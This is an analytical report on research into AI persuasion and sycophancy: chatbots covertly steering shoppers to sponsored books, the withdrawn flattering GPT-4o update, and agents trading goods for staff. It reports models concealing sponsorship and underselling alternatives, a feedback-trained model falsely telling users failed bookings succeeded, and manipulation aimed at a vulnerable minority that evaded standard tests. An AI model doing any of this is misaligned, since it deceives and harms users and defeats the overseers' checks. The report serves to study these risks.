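People in the political experiments judged a policy, and most gave up nothing by changing their minds. Shoppers, however, end up with a product, and they can judge both it and the AI that recommended it. In January and February 2026, researchers at Princeton University ran two preregistered experiments, with their hypotheses and planned analysis recorded beforehand. They asked 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Most of these readers did not know that the system treated a random fifth of the books it showed them as sponsored.

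The readers were choosing books, not AI. They resembled buyers of AI only when they rated the shopping assistant, and those ratings are the closest the experiments come to a decision on whether to renew an AI service.

### Five ways to promote a book

One group used an ordinary search page with ten results, where the two sponsored books came first. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that showed five books at a time, one of them sponsored.

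- **Chat placement:** the sponsored book came first, and the researchers told the model to ignore its status.
- **Active persuasion:** the model described each book, made the sponsored one much more attractive and never mentioned the sponsorship.
- **Labelled persuasion:** the model had the same task, but a notice warned readers that the chatbot would promote some books, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside them.
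- **Concealed persuasion:** the model had to persuade without arousing suspicion and keep its descriptions similar in length.

The researchers divided each chat group among five models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235B.

They measured whether readers chose a sponsored book, whether readers then kept their chosen book or swapped it for $1, and whether readers could tell which books the system had promoted. Readers choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. To test the third outcome, they asked readers whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, towards which books. Readers who had noticed none scored zero for accuracy.

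| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Accuracy among those who noticed | Accuracy across all readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Active persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

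Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself. The 4.4-point gap between search and chat placement could easily be due to chance. Telling the model to persuade added another 34.4 points.

### Noticing and resisting

Most readers never suspected anything, but those who noticed the persuasion were usually right about which books the chatbot was promoting. When the model concealed its aim, it was about 20 points less persuasive, but the share of readers who reported bias fell to a level indistinguishable from that in the two placement groups.

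The labels nearly doubled the accuracy score, but the share choosing a sponsored book fell by 5.7 points. The interval for that change runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so the labels may have helped somewhat or not at all. Even the largest fall in that range would leave 46% of readers choosing a sponsored book, far more than under chat placement. The comparison is also between the two experiments, which recruited people about two weeks apart. A label gives readers information that the model can't influence, so it ought to raise the check share. But it shows only that someone paid for the promotion, so readers still have to work out which parts of the description to discount.

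Other experiments also find that people seldom notice steering. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) describes one in which 179 people did everyday online tasks with a chatbot that included no advertisements, hidden ones or labelled ones. The researchers concluded that people probably wouldn't notice hidden advertisements from a chatbot.

People may be able to resist manipulation without noticing it themselves, and noticing it may not be enough to resist it. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) tested a second AI that monitors a conversation and warns the user about manipulative replies. They divided 150 people among five groups and had them talk with a chatbot that had a script of such replies. The group that got no warnings followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. Warnings at the moment of steering cut this to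 53.7%, yet people in the warned group were no better at flagging manipulative replies themselves, and 80% of all participants flagged none. Flattery and excessive agreement drew the fewest flags (4%) and the highest compliance (77%). Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who had correctly spotted the steering still often chose the promoted product.

The 18-point reduction is a rough estimate because each group had about 30 people. It still gives the market reply some support, since a checking AI helped people who could not have protected themselves by paying closer attention. But someone has to install the checker, and people who have noticed nothing wrong have little reason to install one.

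### Underselling the alternatives

The Princeton researchers listed eleven persuasion strategies and had three AI models look for them in every book description, counting a strategy only when all three agreed. Under active persuasion, emotional language and superlatives were 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in those of other books. Claims that a book matched the reader's own tastes were 65 points more common, and unverifiable praise, such as "critics loved it", was 43 points more common. Provably false praise was rare, with a difference of only 3 points.

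The models also presented unsponsored books less favorably. Caveats and warnings were 55 points more common for these books, and flat, minimal descriptions were 42 points more common. Sponsored books got 67 more words on average.

Readers' choices were most strongly linked to how the chatbot undersold the alternatives. When it hedged about every book except the sponsored one, readers were 20.9 percentage points more likely to choose the sponsored book than when it treated all the books equally. The difference was 18.9 points when it described the other books flatly, and 11.8 points when it used personal appeals. Superlatives had no detectable link with readers' choices, probably because nearly every sponsored book got them, leaving few without them for comparison.

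The models chose their own strategies for each reader, so these links may not be causal. Some readers may have prompted more hedging and also been easier to persuade. A much larger study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), also suggests caution. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, and found that how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

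If the links are causal, they make checking harder. A reader can check an inflated rating against the catalogue, but nothing on the screen shows what the model could have said in favour of the other four books. An assistant that compares software suppliers for a firm could favour one in the same way without saying anything false.

### Satisfied with the chatbot, no surer of the book

After choosing, readers rated the tool and the book on scales from 1 to 5. The researchers then offered them the dollar, explained the experiment, told them which books the system had promoted, and offered the choice again.

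| Group | Experience with the tool | Satisfaction | Confidence that the book suits | Kept the book, before the explanation | Kept the book, after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 3.85 | 4.00 | 3.85 | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat placement | 4.16 | 4.19 | 3.84 | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Active persuasion | 4.16 | 4.16 | 3.79 | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labelled persuasion | 4.03 | 4.11 | 3.78 | 38.8% | 33.8% |
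| Concealed persuasion | 4.08 | 4.11 | 3.76 | 38.2% | 33.0% |

All four chat groups rated their experience higher than the search group did. Satisfaction, an average of answers about things like ease of use, relevance and enjoyment, was also higher with chat, but clearly so only for the first two chat groups. Confidence that the book was a good fit was no higher with chat.

Chat placement, where the model hardly steered anyone, scored as well as active persuasion, so persuasion does not seem to explain readers' satisfaction. They seem to have liked the conversation itself. A tool that is easier and more enjoyable to use is better in those respects, even if it does not improve the choice of book.

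The neutral and persuading chatbots were both rated 4.16, though the share of readers choosing a sponsored book was more than twice as high with the persuading one. The ratings would therefore have given a seller no reason to stop persuading. The labelled chatbot, the only honest one of the three that persuaded, had the lowest experience rating of any chatbot, 0.13 points below active persuasion. That gap could be chance, but if it is real, ratings would slightly favour sellers who hide the sponsorship.

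Even if the ratings were equal, steering could have lowered them slightly. The persuading models described each book, while the researchers told the chat-placement model not to. Readers may have enjoyed the descriptions and disliked the pressure, with the two effects cancelling out. Testing a chatbot that described all five books fairly would settle this, but the experiments didn't include one.

The Princeton researchers take the similar rates of keeping the book as a sign of genuine conviction. That seems too strong, because more than 60% of readers in every group preferred a dollar to their chosen book, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Some may have doubted that the book would arrive, and others may have cared mainly about being paid. The rates show only that steered readers gave up their books about as often as others did.

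Few readers changed their choice after learning about the promotion. Under active persuasion, about 152 readers had kept their book. After the explanation, 26 of them took the dollar and five others went back to the book, so the share keeping the book fell by a net 5.2 percentage points. Under chat placement it fell by 3.2 points, and the difference could be due to chance. Part of the reaction may therefore have been annoyance at the sponsorship, whether or not the chatbot had persuaded anyone.

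Readers who stood by their choice were not necessarily being stubborn, because learning from the explanation that the chatbot had promoted the book gave them little information about whether they would enjoy it. They could find that out only by reading it. The researchers had planned to send the books but ran into logistical problems and paid readers the retail price instead, so the experiments include no opinions from people who had read the book they chose.

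### Whether steering leads to worse choices

The system picked the sponsored books at random from a catalogue of well-liked titles, so they were no worse on average than the rest. Suppose five books are worth $4, $5, $6, $7 and $8 to a particular reader. On average, being steered to a random one costs the reader $2 if they can tell which is best, and nothing if they would have picked at random anyway. The experiments don't show which case is closer to the truth.

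*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a small simulation in which an AI shopping assistant asks customers about their preferences before choosing a product for them. When the assistant asked a question selected to favour the sponsored product, it chose that product in 70% of 40 cases, up from 40% with a neutral question. The change left 12 customers worse off and none better off. All 12 were among the 24 cases where the sponsored product was not the best one. No people took part, so the simulation can't show how often real shoppers would lose out.

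*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) is the clearest follow-up with people. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one designed to be strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers who were paid to persuade had significantly less influence.

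This largely fills the gap left by random sponsorship. People can be talked into a plainly inferior product even when they know the adviser has an interest in what they choose. But the first of the two effects was that the same chatbot helped people avoid a mistake when its aim matched theirs, so a more persuasive adviser could be better or worse for a buyer, depending on what the seller wants it to do.

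Shoppers can also lose by paying more. *The price of advice* (Zac and Gal, 2025) tested how conversational AI recommenders affect consumer spending. According to the competition-policy site ProMarket, people who rely on conversational AI for shopping advice tend to spend more, even when they don't get better products. Zac and Gal attribute this to subtle wording and greater exposure to premium brands, not to any difference in how good people thought the products were.

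### Models told to persuade, and models left to decide

The Princeton researchers gave the models forceful instructions. In two of the three persuading versions, they also told the model that participants had consented to deception, which removed an obvious reason to refuse. So these experiments, like the political ones, measured how well models can persuade people rather than how likely they are to try.

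Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, came closer to testing whether models favour a sponsor when they have a choice. They had 23 models recommend flights and merely suggested that the models favour certain airlines, whose tickets earned a commission. Eighteen models recommended a sponsored flight at almost twice the price more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. Claude Opus 4.5 was thus one of the more reluctant models, although it had the highest rate of all, 67.9%, when told to persuade buyers in the book experiments.

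Claude Opus 4.5 did not show that reluctance in another of the tests by Wu and colleagues, where 98% of the time it failed to disclose that a recommendation was sponsored. A single model's propensity can evidently differ from one kind of conduct to another. The flight tests also had no human customers, so nobody knows how many people would have bought the more expensive ticket.

The largest chatbots also don't advertise the way the experiments did. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), ChatGPT in May 2026 showed ads below the answer to some users of its free and cheapest plans, and none to users of its more expensive plans. That is closer to chat placement than to active persuasion. Google, however, allowed ads inside its AI-written search summaries in some markets. The money at stake is growing. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026)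 cites OpenAI's report that its ads had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. It also argues that better assistance can make advertising more valuable, while making users lose more when the ads get in the way. A company with a more capable assistant could therefore be more tempted to steer buyers, but also have more to lose if caught.

### Five similar models and a single adviser

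None of the differences between the five models was statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. Each model had only about 80 readers in each version. Under active persuasion, Claude Opus 4.5 was 20.3 points ahead of GPT-5.2, a gap that would matter a great deal if it were real. With labels, GPT-5.2 was 4.4 points ahead, which suggests that at least some of the first gap was chance.

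Larger groups still wouldn't show whether capability increases sway, because all five models were among the leading ones of early 2026. Testing that would require including much older or smaller models, with the same instructions and catalogue, as in the political experiments that estimated the effect of scale. It would also help to have readers finish the books and rate them a month later. If more capable models sold more sponsored books and readers later liked those books less, the case that sway grows with capability would be much stronger. If readers liked them just as well, the more capable models might be better at presenting any decent book.

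The readers were also unusually isolated. The researchers asked them not to look the books up online and gave them no second adviser or reviews of the chatbot from earlier customers. Some defences take little effort. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short request from the user removed the bias towards sponsored products in all twelve models tested. Asking for a table may work because the model then has to describe every option on the same terms, which leaves less room to undersell some of them. But those tests did not involve human shoppers, the paper's optimistic conclusion does not extend to harmful sponsored products, and a model strictly instructed to persuade might fill in the table selectively.

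Competition between advisers also protects buyers, if people value a good adviser enough to switch. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) let people pay to choose between two systems that recommended products. People were willing to pay for the better system but underestimated how much they would gain from it.

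## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

Researchers told the models in the experiments on politics and book buying to persuade, but the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in April 2025 flattered its users without any such instruction. The company had changed the training of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, partly by adding a reward based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. It withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of how a worse product had passed its checks because the people who tried it liked it.

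### From release to withdrawal

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Staff monitored its use over the next two days, and by 27 April they could see that it was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation, to limit the damage. On 28 April they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and the longer one on 2 May.

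About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. The updated model flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for encouragement, which it gave. By 30 April, the blogger Willison (2025) was calling the problem a big story and had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it.

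Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests with fixed questions and safety tests, mainly for whether the model would help with malicious plans. Experienced staff also spent time talking to it. The company then ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of people using the old one. These reactions include thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use.

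The model did well in automated tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for it either, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company chose to go with the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

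Pessimists can point to those test results, because users' reactions failed to reveal the problem and led the company to release the update despite its own experts' doubts. Optimists can note that OpenAI began restoring the old version three days after completing the release, far sooner than any regulator or court could have acted.

### How the reward came to favour flattery

OpenAI post-trains a ChatGPT model in two steps. The model first learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes replies that are scored on several signals, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

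The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the model's memory of earlier conversations and its use of recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

An example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 6 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 5 and 9. Training favours the reply with the higher weighted average of the two scores.

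| Weight of the main signal | Weight of users' ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| 0.56 | 0.44 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| 0.44 | 0.56 | 6.9 | 7.2 |

The weight of the main signal falls by 0.12 with each row. The honest reply still scores higher after two reductions, but after the third the flattering reply does, and training starts to push the model towards it. A developer who tested each reduction separately, starting from a weight of 0.80, would have seen the honest reply score higher every time.

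OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account reports retraining the model without the new signal, which would have shown how much of the flattery came from it. Some sycophancy has other sources. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, saved at different stages of training. Even before post-training, every model deferred to claims in the user's message. Dropping a correct answer when the user objected was largely absent before post-training but present in every version after it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that excessive validation of the user rose sharply when models learned to imitate example answers. A model trained without thumbs-up data would therefore probably still be somewhat sycophantic.

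The incident provides little evidence about whether more capable models sway people more. OpenAI said the update was meant to improve the model's default personality. The update made the model more likely to flatter users, but there is no sign that it made the model much better at flattery. The incident is, however, a real example of a company unintentionally selecting for a model that sways people.

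### Flattery that only some users receive

The flattery in the April update was easy to catch because it was crude and because so many people received it. Even someone who knew nothing about AI could recognise it from a single screenshot. An experiment from 2024 shows how training on users' ratings can lead to behaviour that is much harder to see.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small open models on ratings from users simulated by other AI models. The conversations were about personal problems, risky decisions, politics and travel bookings. In each round, the researchers trained the model to produce more conversations like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated.

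At the start, the model behaved well in nearly all cases, but within a few rounds it had learned to encourage harmful plans when users wanted its approval. In the booking conversations, the tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

The researchers then repeated the conversations about personal problems with a new set of simulated users, most of whom marked down harmful encouragement. As few as 2% rewarded it. The model learned to recognise that minority from background information about each user, and it behaved badly only towards them.

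An A/B test on 1,000 such users would include about 20 at-risk people, who would give higher ratings. A randomly chosen reviewer would have a 98% chance of seeing only good behaviour. Standard sycophancy tests didn't help either, since the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original.

Checks during training sometimes replaced one harmful behaviour with another. When a second AI model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but began nudging users not to book. Adding ordinary safety training improved the models' scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

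These results show that training on ratings can cause bad behaviour, but not how often it does so in real products. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and Williams and colleagues call one of their set-ups unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in models with up to 27 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. Training over longer conversations didn't make the behaviour significantly worse, though they suspect their training method was too unstable to show an effect.

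Some anecdotal evidence suggests that the public noticed only the crude part of the problem with ChatGPT. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* cites reports in Rolling Stone of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and notes that this was happening before the April update made it much worse. Nobody knows how common such cases were. But these users are unlikely to complain that the product agrees with them too much, and most other customers would never see their conversations.

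### What ordinary flattery earns

People's responses to the ordinary level of flattery in AI products are a better test of whether the correction depended on the flattery being crude. In October 2025, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported on 11 leading models and two experiments with 1,604 people. *Science* published an extended version the following March (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people.

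The models approved of users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The GPT-4o version tested dated from November 2024, well before the update that caused the outcry.

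In one of the first two experiments, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict of this kind and read an AI reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat each person's actions as either justified or unjustified. The flattering version approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial products did.

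| Effect of the flattering AI, compared with the disapproving one | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the reply's quality | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Willingness to use it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

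The messages participants wrote to the other person in the conflict show a similar effect. Seventy-five percent apologised or admitted fault after disapproving replies, compared with 50% after flattering ones.

Participants showed little sign of noticing the flattery. They called the flattering AI "objective" or "fair" about as often as others said this of the disapproving one. In the experiment added in the *Science* version, 801 people read the same AI-written replies, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written the replies. People who believed a reply came from an AI trusted it less and rated its quality lower, but flattery distorted their judgment just as much.

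A 9% rise in ratings could change which product wins. Under the earlier model of a buyer's verdict, a flattering product with a quality of 65 would score about 71 and beat an honest rival at 70. The café owner who clearly hopes to sign the lease and asks whether it is sound may prefer an assistant that says it is.

However, the 9% figure probably overstates the advantage of flattery over fair advice, because the researchers compared flattery with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. In the conversations about real conflicts, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been in the right, with good reason to rate an AI poorly when it kept telling them they were wrong.

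### How much flattery people want

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with a more flattering one. They gave 1,500 people decisions from 30 areas, such as how to invest, how much to give away and what a share price would do. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help or after talking to a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

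Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that didn't. The researchers told the more flattering version to make users feel confident in their leaning, and the gap grew to 59 points.

On five-point scales, participants rated the more flattering version 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that difference could be due to chance. They preferred GPT-5.2, the better model, to GPT-4o by a larger margin of 5.6 points.

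This result can be consistent with the one from Cheng and colleagues. People may prefer agreement to disapproval but gain little from more agreement than products already offer. The type of question also matters, since hearing that you treated a friend badly hurts more than hearing a case against an investment. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing products may already be close to the amount of validation that users like best. If so, the April update exceeded that amount, and OpenAI retreated in response to users' preferences, but only to a level that customers find comfortable, which is not the same as giving honest advice.

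The effect on decisions was more encouraging. Talking to the ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, although 82% of the 249 researchers surveyed had expected it to push them further apart. It also made people's answers more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the replies outweighed the flattery. A buyer can therefore be flattered and still end up better off, as in the earlier example where both products improved.

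The more flattering version had no detectable effect on how far apart people's choices were. The extra flattery had cancelled most of what people gained from hearing the other side, but usefulness ratings fell by only 0.07 points out of five. A seller looking at customer feedback could easily have missed that drop or blamed it on something else.

### Sycophancy from one generation to the next

Early research gave the pessimists some support. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a 2023 finding that larger language models more often repeated the answer a user seemed to prefer. If that trend had continued, today's models would be far more sycophantic than those of three years ago.

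Later measurements don't show such a rise. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed with users' opinions much less than the models behind early versions of ChatGPT did. Part of the improvement came from the newer models giving many more neutral answers instead of taking a position.

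Conlon and Schwardmann also made the broadest comparison, sending the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the view the user leaned toward than against it. The first few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but since 2024 the upward trend has been small and could be due to chance. At that rate, models would need about ten years to become as sycophantic as the deliberately flattering chatbot. The comparison covers only the first reply to short messages, so it would miss a model that gives in to the user later in a conversation.

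Sycophancy rose and then fell across successive generations of Google's Gemini. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested eight versions of Gemini on 350 prompts designed to invite flattery or agreement, and scored the replies from 1 (neutral) to 5 (enthusiastically sycophantic). Without special instructions, the average score rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5, then fell with Gemini 3.0. Averaged over all test conditions, the best Gemini 3.0 model scored 1.42, almost the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash at 1.43.

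Within a generation, greater ability had no consistent effect on sycophancy either. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more sycophantic than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, while in the next generation the larger models were slightly less sycophantic than the smaller one. Keough also found that sycophantic replies were more likely to be inaccurate, and that this link grew stronger with each generation, even though the newest models were less sycophantic than those before them.

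Keough's evidence calls for some caution because he worked alone and his main judge, a Gemini 3.0 model, was also the best performer in the test. The five people who checked its scores included Keough and three of his family members. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, gave lower sycophancy scores overall, which suggests that the Gemini judge was at least not lenient.

OpenAI's own tests show much larger falls in sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (7 August 2025) gives the latest GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145, compared with 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. In early measurements of real conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users of GPT-5 and 75% less common among paying ones. GPT-4o was evidently still quite sycophantic three months after public pressure had forced a correction.

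Anthropic also reports less sycophancy in its newer models. *Anthropic sycophancy reduction metrics for Claude 4.5 model family* (2026), which summarises a post by the company, reports that three Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than the earlier Opus 4.1 on tests of sycophancy and of encouraging delusions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, that model was less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more overly discouraging replies, which suggests that a model can also err by disagreeing too much.

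These steep falls are hard to reconcile with the flat trend across 54 models. The developers' tests may focus on the conversations most likely to produce bad replies, where there was most room to improve, while Conlon and Schwardmann used everyday decisions and told each model to be friendly. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so its models may have improved more on that kind of test than elsewhere. That possibility deserves attention because Williams and colleagues found that their models' scores improved while much of the bad behaviour remained.

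Even on the less favourable measurements, sycophancy has not grown along with capability since 2024. More capable models may still be better at flattering people, but none of these tests measured that. How often models flatter people appears to depend mainly on what their developers reward.

### What made developers reduce it

To reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, OpenAI scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in post-training. OpenAI had used the same method, with a different target, in the April update that went wrong. The system card mentions that withdrawn update when it introduces this work, so the update seems to have been at least part of the reason for the work.

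OpenAI's two accounts refer to mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, and to the discovery that many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Neither mentions cancelled subscriptions or lost sales, and the pressure did not come from the user metrics, which had favoured the flattering version. Press coverage and outside scrutiny added to the pressure. A New York Times article about users whose conversations had sent them "spiraling" prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, which considered where more oversight might be necessary.

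Developers reduced sycophancy, at least on their own tests. This qualifies the argument by Cheng and colleagues that developers have little incentive to do so because sycophancy encourages people to use their products. But the developers acted after a public scandal and in response to the risk of serious harm, and a slightly flattering lease review is unlikely to cause either.

Customers also push in the other direction, as OpenAI found when users protested at losing an older model's personality. The company has tried to make its release decisions depend less on such reactions. In its May 2025 account, it promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy to its checks. In the model described earlier in this report, this would raise the check share in the developer's own verdict but leave the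 customer's unchanged.

Customers can also reduce sycophancy themselves. Keough found that a short instruction to put truth before agreement cut the average sycophancy score from 2.21 to 1.16. It worked better than an elaborate checking procedure in seven of the eight Gemini versions. A firm could add such an instruction once for all its staff, but as with a checking AI, someone would first have to suspect a problem.

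Outsiders may also find it hard to tell whether the improvement lasts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for its August update to ChatGPT, has no section on sycophancy. The closest measure it reports is emotional reliance in long simulated conversations, where 96.1% of the new main model's replies met OpenAI's standards, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced. OpenAI considers the two broadly comparable on this measure and saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the new model with real users. But a model that avoids making people dependent on it can still overpraise their plans.

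## A market in which some people had weaker AI agents

Buyers can also misjudge an AI system that doesn't flatter them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when 69 of the company's employees let AI agents trade their belongings for them. The agents traded in four markets, and in two of these about half of them ran on a weaker model. People with weaker agents got worse deals, but their ratings afterwards barely differed from those of the other participants.

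### Four copies of one market

Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned each interview into instructions for an agent and gave everyone a budget of $100. The agents then advertised goods, haggled and closed deals with one another on Slack without consulting the people they represented.

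The same people and goods went through four markets at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the four, an all-Opus market, was real, meaning that people handed over the goods and paid for them. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants saw the results of all four markets and answered a survey before learning which one was real or how they differed.

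People were assigned models at random, so the two mixed markets allow a fair comparison of the models. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
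| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

In the clearest example, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent acting for the same owner in another market sold it to the same person for $38.

Relative to the mean price of $20.05 across the four markets, Opus gained about 13% when selling and 12% when buying. The selling difference of $2.68 is 22% of the median price of $12, but the mean is a better comparison because a few expensive items can pull up an average difference in dollars. Anthropic cautions that the agents chose their own trading partners, so these figures may overstate the effect if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. That would still have been an advantage for the person it represented.

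The blogger dgallitelli draws a more dramatic comparison from Anthropic's appendix. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers, 30% more than the $18.63 they got from Opus buyers. However, Haiku sellers got an average of $18.84 from Opus buyers, slightly more than Opus sellers got from them. These averages mix different goods, so the same-item estimates are more reliable.

Extra deals aren't always an advantage either. In the real market, an Opus agent bought someone a snowboard identical to one they already owned.

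### What 17 out of 28 can show

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06, both almost exactly at the midpoint. On a seven-point scale, people with Opus were 0.22 points more satisfied with their deals than people with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

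In the survey, participants also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked their Opus result higher and 11 ranked their Haiku result higher.

If the model made no difference, each of the 28 people would be equally likely to prefer Opus's result or Haiku's. Under a sign test, chance alone would then give a split at least this uneven, with 11 or fewer people on one side, 34.5% of the time.

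Anthropic calls the inequality "imperceptible", but the data fit both people not noticing it and people noticing it a little. The preference result fits any true share of people preferring Opus between about 42% and 76%. Only a split of 20 to 8 or wider would have passed the usual 5% threshold for significance, and even if 70% of such people really preferred the Opus result, a group of 28 would pass it only about half the time. The satisfaction ratings are just as imprecise, fitting anything from a disadvantage of about 0.3 points for Opus to an advantage of 0.7.

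The average fairness rating could also miss advantages that people noticed. If one end of the scale stood for the seller and the other for the buyer, a strong agent would push ratings one way when it sold at a high price and the other way when it bought at a low one. These shifts could cancel out in the average.

A person could also reasonably rank a Haiku result higher. By dgallitelli's figures, the average person took part in about five deals in each mixed market. At around $2.50 a deal, the price differences add up to about $13, and someone who liked what they had bought in the Haiku market might think it worth the extra $13.

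### Inferior without anyone noticing

Nobody tried to sway the people who gave these verdicts, whereas the chatbots steered readers towards sponsored books. The agents tried to persuade one another, not the people they represented. One pleaded for a bicycle in the voice of a weary cowboy because its user had asked for that style. People could fail to notice a worse service simply because they lacked a good standard for judging it.

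The owner of the bicycle would normally see only one price, $38. If that was above the lowest price they had been willing to accept, they would have no reason to complain. The survey, however, showed participants the results of all four markets. Real customers would usually have less information, and might notice even less than the participants did.

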